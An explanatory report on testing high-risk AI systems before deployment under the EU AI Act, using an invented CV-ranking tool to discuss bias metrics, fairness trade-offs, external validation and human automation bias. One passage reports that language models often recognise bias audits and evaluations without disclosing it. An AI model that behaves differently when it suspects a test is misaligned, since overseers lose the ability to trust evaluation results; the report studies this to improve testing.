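# Testing the socio-technical risks of high-risk AI systems before deployment

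## What are socio-technical risks, and which AI systems count as high-risk?

Employers, schools, hospitals and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets an interview, a university place, a loan or a benefit. European Union (EU) law classes many of these systems as high-risk and will require the companies that build them to test them before they go on sale. Testing the software alone misses many of the possible harms, because people can also be harmed by how staff use a system and how an organisation acts on its output. Researchers call these wider risks socio-technical.

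Take an invented example. A company builds a tool that reads CVs, scores each one and ranks the applicants for a vacancy. It sells the tool to 50 employers, who together receive 100,000 applications a year. The company means the tool to help recruiters choose whom to interview for office jobs. An applicant can come to harm in at least four ways:

- The model is biased. It learned from the past decisions of managers who disliked career breaks, so it gives lower scores to parents who took time off.
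- A recruiter trusts the ranking too much. The instructions tell recruiters to look at every CV, but a recruiter with 300 applications and one afternoon reads the top ten.
- An employer uses the tool for a job it was not built for, such as choosing which of its current staff to make redundant.
- A rejected applicant cannot contest the result. The applicant gets a standard email, does not know that software ranked the CV, and has nobody to ask for a second look.

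Only the bias shows up when engineers run the model by itself on a file of test CVs. The other problems lie with recruiters and employers, and those problems also affect how much damage the bias does. Suppose the model wrongly drops a well-qualified applicant from 8th place to 15th. A recruiter who reads the top twenty CVs will still find the applicant, but the same error will hide the applicant from a recruiter who reads only the top ten.

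A socio-technical risk is a risk of harm that arises from a system together with its users, the people it affects and the institution around it. The idea is older than today's AI. Safety engineers once judged a whole plant by checking each component for faults, which works badly when people and software affect each other in ways nobody can list in advance. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this lesson to AI in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They argue that context determines whether something a model can do will hurt anyone, and they divide evaluation into three layers that take in progressively more of that context.

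Capability evaluation covers the system and its technical parts, such as its outputs and training data. Human interaction evaluation covers whether the system works for the people who use it, which of them it works badly for, and whether they rely on it too much. Systemic impact evaluation covers the wider setting in which the system is used, from a single clinic to the whole economy. For misinformation, for example, a capability test can show how often a model produces false statements. Whether readers believe those statements depends on who the readers are and how the application labels its output, and the damage to public knowledge depends on factors such as the strength of fact-checking institutions.

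In the CV example, the bias belongs to the capability layer. The trusting recruiter and the redundancy round belong mostly to human interaction, where Weidinger and colleagues warn that real use often departs from intended use. The missing appeal fits best under systemic impact because it concerns the employer as an institution. That layer also includes a harm that no single employer could notice. If all 50 employers rank applicants with the same model, anyone it marks down loses out at every one of them.

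The three layers come from a paper on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound, and the paper only suggests that they may suit other kinds of AI. They still seem applicable to a CV-ranker, which may not be generative, because the argument depends on what people do with an output and hardly at all on how the model made it. The group also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI it knew of up to October 2023, and found that most tested the capability layer and few tested the other two.

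### Why harms to rights are hard to estimate

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets the rules for high-risk systems, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If one applicant in a thousand loses an interview because of bias in the CV tool, that is 100 people a year across the 50 employers. That figure covers only the probability of harm, and the company can't easily estimate even that.

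To measure how often the tool wrongly rejects people, the company would have to know which rejected applicants deserved an interview, but nobody interviewed them to find out. The applicants cannot help much either. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives hiring as an example where it is difficult to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system produced a particular output. The rate of wrongful rejections will also differ between employers, depending on how far down the list their recruiters read.

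Severity is in some ways harder to assess, because more data would not settle it. Losing an interview matters far more to an applicant who has been out of work for a year than to one with three other offers. An applicant whom the tool marks down for ethnic origin has suffered discrimination even if someone else would have got the job anyway. There is no agreed unit for adding up these harms, or for comparing a small wrong to many people with a grave wrong to a few.

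Organisations also tend to overlook the rights in question. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on 38 interviews in five EU countries with experts and with organisations that build or use systems likely to count as high-risk. None of those organisations assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mostly at data protection, technical faults and legal or business risk, and some also checked for bias. Nobody interviewed about employment mentioned the freedom to choose an occupation, even though hiring systems determine who gets considered for work. The sample is small, and the interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the relevant duties applied, so they provide limited evidence of how firms will behave under the law.

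### The two routes to high-risk status

In the AI Act, "high-risk" is a legal label based on a system's purpose, and it is applied without measuring how dangerous the system is. The Act bans a short list of practices, requires transparency in some other cases, leaves most AI alone, and places the bulk of its requirements on high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk by either of two routes.

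One route is through product safety law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must pass a third-party conformity assessment, in which a body other than the manufacturer checks whether it meets the legal requirements. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. In July 2026 the EU narrowed this route through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would normally not count, while software that stops the doors closing on a passenger would. The same law moved machinery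 into a separate part of Annex I, so AI in machines will mainly have to meet the EU's machinery rules.

The other route runs through the use itself. Annex III lists eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border management
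- justice and democratic processes

Within each area, the Act names particular uses, such as scoring exams and assessing whether someone can have a loan. For recruitment, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the uses as placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications (including CV screening) and evaluating candidates. The invented tool clearly falls within these uses.

Article 6(3) contains an exemption, often called the filter, for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they perform only "a narrow procedural task" or a preparatory one. The company might argue that its ranking only prepares the recruiter's choice, but it would probably lose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), a hiring tool can be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even where a human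 has the last word, according to Angene (2026) in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The filter also does not apply to any Annex III system that profiles people, and predicting how well someone will perform at work is a standard case of profiling.

Other systems are less clear-cut, and the company that wants the exemption decides whether it applies. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, though the 2026 amendments reduced the information it has to enter. FRA fears that companies will use the filter as a loophole and wants the Commission to read it narrowly. FRA's interviews give this worry some support, because people talking about the same system sometimes disagreed on whether it was high-risk. FRA also cites a 2023 review by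 the Munich organisation Applied AI of more than 100 systems in business use. The reviewers classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not place about 40%. These percentages are out of date because the reviewers worked from a text that did not yet contain the filter.

The Act divides duties between the provider, usually called the developer, and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. In the example, the software company is the provider and each of the 50 employers is a deployer. An employer that built its own CV tool would be both. An employer that set up a general-purpose AI assistant to rank applicants would also, in effect, be both, because whoever turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's obligations.

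This split is an awkward fit for socio-technical risk, because the provider knows the model and must test it before launch, while the deployer knows the recruiters, their workload and what happens to complaints.

### The duty to test, and when it starts

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, requires testing as part of a wider duty to manage risk throughout a system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must estimate the risks that arise when deployers use the system for its intended purpose, meaning the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies. It must also estimate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. It must then take protective measures until the remaining, or residual,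 risk is "acceptable", a term the article does not define.

The provider must test the system before placing it on the market, even if it has also run tests during development. It must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. For the CV tool, the company might require at least 95% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters consider qualified to rank in the top twenty. Setting the threshold first prevents the company from lowering it to 85% after the system scores 88%. It doesn't ensure that 95% is the right target or that the company measures the right thing. Providers are waiting for technical standards to address both.

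On paper, the duty extends further beyond the model than one might expect. It covers foreseeable misuse, which is what using a recruitment tool to choose whom to make redundant looks like. It also covers the recruiter who trusts the tool too much, because the provider must consider the knowledge and training it can expect deployers to have and the context in which they will probably work. Tests must also show that the system meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including effective human oversight, and it is hard to see how a company could show that without testing the tool with people.

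But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The company can build a screen that shows the reasons for a score, but it cannot make an employer answer the rejected applicant's email. Of the four causes of harm in the example, a provider's testing is therefore most likely to leave out the missing appeal.

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed them by sixteen months for Annex III, to 2 December 2027, and by twelve months for Annex I, to 2 August 2028, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, Parliament voted for the change on 16 June 2026, the Council approved it on 29 June, and the regulation, dated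 8 July, was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) places the adoption in June, when Parliament voted, but the date to cite is 8 July, which appears in the law's title.

Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only given itself more time. For testing, a less obvious rule may matter as much as the new dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling the same model. If the company launches its CV tool in November 2027, it can sell it to new employers without ever running the tests that Article 9 requires, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Software changes often, so the effect of this exemption will depend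 largely on what authorities count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. In the meantime, EU law on data protection and discrimination applies to all these systems.

The United States has no general act of this kind. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* contrasts the EU's bans on some uses with American reliance on voluntary risk management guidelines. Binding rules come from regulators that each cover one field, and from the states. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices, including those that contain AI, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces federal discrimination law against employers however they choose their staff. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in 2024 to cover employers' use of AI in hiring. A company selling the CV tool in the United States would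 find many laws on discriminatory results, but no general federal duty to test the tool before the first sale.

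## What can tests of the model and its data show?

Model testing means running a system on fixed inputs without a human user. It can detect only one of the four causes of harm in the CV example, the biased scores, but it can measure that bias before any employer buys the tool.

### A test on held-out data

Developers usually set aside part of their data before they build a model, then test the finished model on that part. They do this because a model can in effect memorise the examples it learned from, and so do better on them than on new people. For the CV tool, the company might set aside 1,000 of the applications it has collected until the design is final.

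The company has to decide whom those 1,000 applications should represent. If they all come from two large banks, the test will show how the tool treats people who apply to banks, but little about how it treats people who apply to a charity or a local council. The company can also distort the sample by leaving people out. If it discards every CV that the software cannot read properly, it removes applicants whose CVs have unusual layouts or list foreign qualifications, who may be the people the tool treats worst.

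The company also has to decide which error matters more. The tool makes a false negative when it rejects a qualified applicant, and a false positive when it selects an unqualified one. A false positive wastes a recruiter's time and may take an interview slot from a better applicant, but a false negative harms applicants more directly. To count either error, the company needs a label for each CV that records whether the applicant was qualified. No source for these labels is perfect, but the company could ask three experienced recruiters to read the CVs without seeing the tool's scores, and treat an applicant as qualified if at least two of them would offer an interview.

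The company then computes the results for each group separately. A tool that wrongly rejects 5% of all qualified applicants may reject 4% of those in a large group and 10% of those in a group one-fifth the size. Many CVs do not state a person's ethnicity, so the company may have to ask applicants for it or guess it from their names, and guessing adds errors.

Last, the company compares the results with the thresholds it wrote down beforehand, as Article 9 of the AI Act requires. If the limit is 5% in every group, the tool in this example fails, even though its overall figure is exactly 5%. The company should also decide in advance which comparisons will count. With ten groups and six measures, it would have 60 results to choose from, and a few would look good or bad by luck.

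### The impact ratio

One common measure that needs no labels is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose the CV tool selects 180 of 600 applicants in group A (30%) and 84 of 400 in group B (21%). The impact ratio for group B is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. In the United States, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have had to select 96 people from group B, 12 more than it did, to reach 0.80.

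A ratio of 0.70 means that the tool selected people from group B much less often in this test. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap this wide would occur in fewer than one test in 500, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the ratio does not show why the gap exists, and the cause may lie outside the model.

Suppose the 1,000 people applied for two different jobs. For a trainee post, the tool selects half of the applicants from each group (150 of 300 in group A and 55 of 110 in group B). For a manager's post, it selects a tenth from each (30 of 300 and 29 of 290). Within each job, the impact ratio is 1.0. The combined ratio is still 0.70, because most of group B applied for the post that is harder to get.

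The four-fifths guideline can also miss bias. A tool that selected 30% of both groups would have a selection-rate ratio of 1.0 even if it chose the best people from group A and picked at random from group B. The ratio also understates disparities when employers interview nearly everyone. If a tool selects 90% of group A and 80% of group B, the ratio is 0.89 and the tool passes, although it rejects people from group B twice as often.

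A low ratio is a reason to investigate. The company would look at each job separately, find out which features of a CV lower the scores of group B, and ask whether those features matter for the work. US practice follows a similar order. According to the National Law Review, the Guidelines tell employers how to show that a selection procedure with an adverse impact is still related to the job and necessary for the business.

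The Guidelines may not remain federal policy for much longer. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government, concluded that they adopt "an unconstitutional reading of Title VII", the federal law against discrimination at work. On 31 July, the government's personnel office removed references to them from the rules for federal hiring. In *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*, the law firm NT Lakis expects the removal to have limited effect on private employers.

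The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) also plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, but the EEOC had not issued one when the National Law Review described the plan. The proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Companies will probably keep calculating the ratio either way, if only because New York City's bias-audit law also uses it.

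### Why a tool cannot be equal in every way

The impact ratio measures how close a tool comes to selection parity, which means selecting the same share of each group. Two other definitions of fairness are common, and both need labels. A tool has equal error rates if its false negative rate and false positive rate are each the same in every group. It has equal predictive value if the people it selects are equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they belong to.

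All of these sound like things a fair tool should have. But Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that equal error rates and equal predictive value conflict whenever the groups differ in how many of their members are qualified. The proof rests on one identity:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

For the CV tool, the symbols have these meanings:

- p is the base rate, the share of a group's applicants who are qualified.
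- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of selected applicants who are qualified.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool selects.

The identity comes from counting people. In a group of N applicants, pN are qualified, and the tool selects p(1−FNR)N of them. For every qualified person it selects, it also selects (1−PPV)/PPV unqualified people. If PPV is 0.6, for example, it selects two unqualified people for every three qualified. Multiplying p(1−FNR)N by (1−PPV)/PPV gives the number of unqualified people selected. Dividing that number by (1−p)N, the number of unqualified people in the group, gives the false positive rate.

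A rather weak tool might have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both groups, with 30% of group A and 20% of group B qualified. The false positive rate is then 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7 = 20% for group A and 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7, or about 11.7%, for group B. These rates follow from the PPV, the FNR and the share of qualified applicants, so the company can equalise them only by giving up something else. The table shows one way to do this, with 300 applicants in each group.

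| | Group A | Group B with equal predictive value | Group B with equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Qualified and selected | 63 | 42 | 42 |
| Unqualified and selected | 42 | 28 | 48 |
| All selected | 105 | 70 | 90 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 47% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 11.7% | 20% |
| Impact ratio against group A | – | 0.67 | 0.86 |

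The version of the tool with equal predictive value fails the four-fifths guideline. The version with equal error rates passes, but only because it selects 20 more unqualified people from group B and no more qualified ones. Few employers would want that, and recruiters might learn to distrust the group B names on their lists. A company could reasonably decide that equal false negative rates matter most for a CV tool, since wrongful rejection hurts applicants, and both versions have equal false negative rates. People in group B could just as reasonably object to the version with equal predictive value because its impact ratio is 0.67, especially if they doubt that only 20% of them are qualified.

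The priorities change when a positive result can harm the person assessed. Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A false positive can mean a harsher penalty for someone who would not have reoffended. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that Black and white defendants rated high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend.

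Both findings were correct. The data covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among them, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, so under the identity the two groups' error rates had to differ.

The conflict disappears if the groups have the same base rate or if the tool never makes a mistake, but a company can't count on either. Someone therefore has to choose which measure should be equal across groups. Testing can't settle that choice, because fairness, as Chouldechova puts it, is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The AI Act does not name a measure, so for now the provider chooses, although a draft European standard on bias may narrow its options. A provider that calculates every measure can publish the one that makes its product look best. If it commits to a measure before the test and explains why, employers can at least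 dispute the choice.

### Testing against the wrong label

Error rates and predictive values are only as reliable as the labels used to calculate them. The standard example is an old one, but any developer could still make the same mistake. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

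The disparity arose because the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's health care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A held-out test could easily have missed this problem. If it had compared predicted costs with actual costs, an algorithm that forecast spending accurately would have passed, because the test would have rested on the same mistaken assumption as the model. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness instead.

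The same failure could occur with the CV tool, which learned from the decisions of managers who disliked career breaks. If the company also tests the tool against those managers' decisions, each parent it wrongly marks down will count as a correct rejection, and the false negative rate for parents will be misleadingly low. The panel of independent recruiters is a better source of labels, provided its members do not share the managers' dislike of career breaks. Job performance would be better still, but data on it exist only for people who were hired.

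### Why results from one place may not hold in another

Even if its labels are good, a developer's data may not represent the places where customers will use the system. External validation checks for this by testing the model on people from places whose data was not used to build it. The best-known example of why this is needed is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals.

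Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic released a model to predict which patients would develop sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers then tested it on patients in several health systems. It was poor at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not, and its performance did not match the results of Epic's own validation.

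Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons. For instance, the model used antibiotics as a predictor, although doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. Epic had also tested the model against outcome labels that were not based on clinical criteria. And a model that works on one hospital's patients may not work as well on another's.

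Epic released a second version in 2022, and Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems. They measured its AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1.0. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own, so this time the vendor's figures were fairly close to the study's. Each health system had first tuned the model on its own past patients, which probably improved the results.

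However, the study found that hospitals needed different alarm thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan would have had to set the alarm at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected, or give its nurses far too many alerts. Even with the right threshold for each site, between 74% and 87% of the patients the model flagged did not develop sepsis.

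The choice of population mattered here too. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour for patients without a blood count. They therefore had to exclude those who already met the criteria for sepsis by then, which removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site.

The result also depends on what the testers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports two evaluations of the second version on the same 31,951 hospital stays. The usual method, which takes each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis, gave an AUROC of 0.86. But the model produces new scores throughout a stay, and staff have to react to them as they come. When the researchers counted every prediction separately, the AUROC fell to 0.62, and the share of alarms that were correct fell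 from 14.5% to 4%. A hospital that had seen only the AUROC of 0.86 would have had little warning of how many false alarms to expect.

The company with the CV tool cannot test at 50 employers before it has any customers. But it can keep all the data from some employers out of training and test the tool on those employers' applicants, which comes closer to such a test than using a random sample of its data. If the results differ widely among those employers, the next customer can learn very little from the average.

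### Bias audits of language models

Many newer hiring tools rely on a large language model, a general-purpose system that generates text, to read CVs. Researchers often audit such models by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, a method economists developed to test human employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* with 14 models and 24,024 pairs of profiles per model, using real US job advertisements. Each model had to answer yes or no to whether the applicant should get a first phone interview.

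The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted applicants with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names, a somewhat larger gap than the 1.6 points found in a large field experiment with human employers. Of the 13 later models, seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and the other six showed no significant gap after correction for the number of comparisons.

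The trend rests on a single model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation as a whole. Even so, it seems that a company would need to repeat its audit every time it switches models. If it audited its tool in 2023 and then switched to a newer model, it could be warning employers about the wrong group.

Swapping names also tests for only one kind of bias. The invented CV tool marks down career breaks, and both CVs in a pair would have the same breaks, so the audit would miss this. To detect it, the company would have to make pairs of CVs that differ in their career breaks.

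Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested how much an audit's design affects its result. They sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates side by side. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. But listing a candidate first raised their rank by about a tenth of a place, an effect at least comparable in size to any the researchers found for race.

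The researchers took two precautions that any company could copy. First, they planted artificial biases of known size in the results and checked that the analysis recovered them. It reliably found large ones but not the smallest, so "no bias found" here means no bias above a certain size. Second, they checked whether the groups had received comparable applications. In one part of the study, Black names had ended up on weaker applications. This made it look as if rewording the instructions had shifted the models' scores against Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the effect shrank to 0.01 once the researchers compared similar applications. The combined impact ratio of 0.70 for the two jobs was misleading in much the same way.

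Language models are harder to test than a conventional scoring formula because they can recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one CV under names that signalled different races, the models ranked the candidates equal every time. When asked in an open question what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. This means that the ties can't be used to predict how the models would treat candidates who really differ. It doesn't prove that the models hid a preference, because they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby.

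The problem goes beyond hiring, and testers cannot rely on a model's output to show whether it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. In December 2026 the institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that its pre-launch tests suggest several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

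A pre-launch test is valid only if the system behaves the same way in the test as it will in use. If a model treats job applicants more carefully whenever a request looks like an audit, a clean audit result may not carry over to real hiring decisions.

The obvious remedy is to make the test resemble real use. Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank candidates of clearly different quality and rotated the names so that each group had strong and weak CVs equally often. The models' outputs then identified the task as a fairness test, unprompted, in only 2% of cases. Real applications from the held-out set have a similar advantage because nobody wrote them as a test. The company could run both sets of applications through the finished tool, in the same format and with the same instructions that employers will use.

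## How can the people who will use the system be tested with it?

The CV tool can pass every test of its model and still lead to bad hiring decisions. Some recruiters will ask it the wrong question, for instance by pasting in an old job description. Some will trust it when it is wrong, or ignore it when it is right. Others will work around it, for instance by going back to favouring applicants from familiar universities because the scoring screen is slow. To find out how often these things happen, the company has to test the tool and the recruiters together.

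Researchers have paid most attention to misplaced trust. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and overlook evidence against it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors who use decision software. People can also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, and trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

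The AI Act depends on people avoiding both mistakes. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act explicitly makes the provider responsible for raising awareness, but the deployer controls many causes of the bias, such as workload and staff training. They fear that providers will simply add a warning to the instructions, which takes little effort. An experiment can show whether such a warning helps people catch errors.

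### The basic experiment

The company could recruit 90 recruiters and assign them at random, half to work alone and half to work with the tool. If the recruiters chose for themselves, the keenest users of software might all end up in one group. Everyone reads the same 40 CVs, and an independent panel has already decided which applicants deserve an interview. The company picks the CVs so that the tool is right about 32 applicants and wrong about eight, all of them qualified parents whom it marks down for a career break. The results might look like this:

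| Share of correct decisions | 32 CVs where the tool is right | 8 CVs where the tool is wrong | All 40 CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool by itself | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Recruiters alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Recruiters with the tool | 90% | 40% | 80% |

The tool raises the recruiters' overall accuracy from 75% to 80%, which the company could truthfully advertise. But the recruiters interview about three of the eight parents when they use the tool, and would have interviewed six working alone. In this test, the recruiters catch only 40% of the tool's errors.

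The overall figure also depends on how many errors the company planted. If the tool is wrong about 5% of real applicants instead of 20%, and recruiters behave as they did in the test, their accuracy will be 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%. The company therefore needs the error rate from its model tests as well as the results of the experiment. The 87.5% may still be too high, because recruiters who rarely see the tool fail will probably check its output less carefully.

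How often people agree with the system is not enough to measure automation bias, though *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) used only this measure in an experiment on parole decisions. In the CV example, recruiters with the tool agree with it 84% of the time, compared with 65% for recruiters who never see its advice. Most of that increase comes from accepting good advice, which an agreement rate can't separate from the harm done to the parents.

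In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then see an AI system's answer with its cited sources and change their own answers if they wished. The study scored cases where the AI was right separately from cases where it was wrong. When the AI was right, physicians corrected 64.3% of their wrong answers. When it was wrong, they kept 64.6% of their right answers. Ideally, both scores would be 100%.

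Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though some of the gain may have come from a second look at the question, since no group reconsidered its answers without the AI. Developers often add citations so that users can check an answer, but here the citations may have made some physicians less critical. When physicians thought that no source supported a wrong AI answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that a source did support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been harder to spot anyway.

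### How many errors do overseers catch?

In some experiments, experts miss most of the AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Real products may be wrong less often, so these figures can't be used to estimate how many patients would be harmed. But they suggest that employers can't solve the problem just by assigning oversight to senior staff.

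Training may not solve it either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. The group offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

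The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice left the doctors worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI, while correct advice made them much more accurate. The review also reports that explaining an AI system's output does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. A company that adds explanations to its scoring screen should therefore test the new screen before calling it a safeguard.

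### Do recruiters correct a biased tool?

The closest evidence for the CV tool comes from *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist three of five applicants for a job, with four minutes to read the CVs. Two applicants were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which helped the researchers exclude participants who weren't paying attention.

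Without AI advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. They were then given simulated AI recommendations with different amounts of bias. When the AI recommended only the white applicants for well-paid jobs, participants chose a mostly white shortlist about 90% of the time, compared with about 9% when it recommended only the non-white applicants. With milder bias, modelled on real language models, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendations. In some conditions, even people who rated the advice as poor followed it.

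These results probably overstate how readily professional recruiters would follow the AI. The participants were members of the public with no job at stake, and because the four main applicants were equally good, they could follow the AI without rejecting a better candidate. But real shortlists often contain applicants who are hard to separate, and a biased tool could do much of its damage in those cases.

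In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. They randomly assigned participants to choose one applicant from each pair without AI, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that used both. They paid participants according to how well their choices turned out, and told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

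The professionals often disregarded the advice. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. The biased generic AI still changed the outcome. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased one, so the warning did not make them trust the biased AI less.

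Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, which seems right for the group as a whole. That makes the result more worrying, because people who often overruled the AI still passed on some of its bias. If the company only counts how often recruiters override its tool, it could mistake frequent overrides for good oversight. It needs to compare whom recruiters select with and without the tool, separately for each group of applicants.

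In follow-up interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Redesigning the screen won't change that, so the employer would have to tell recruiters that they may reject the tool's advice and give them time to do so.

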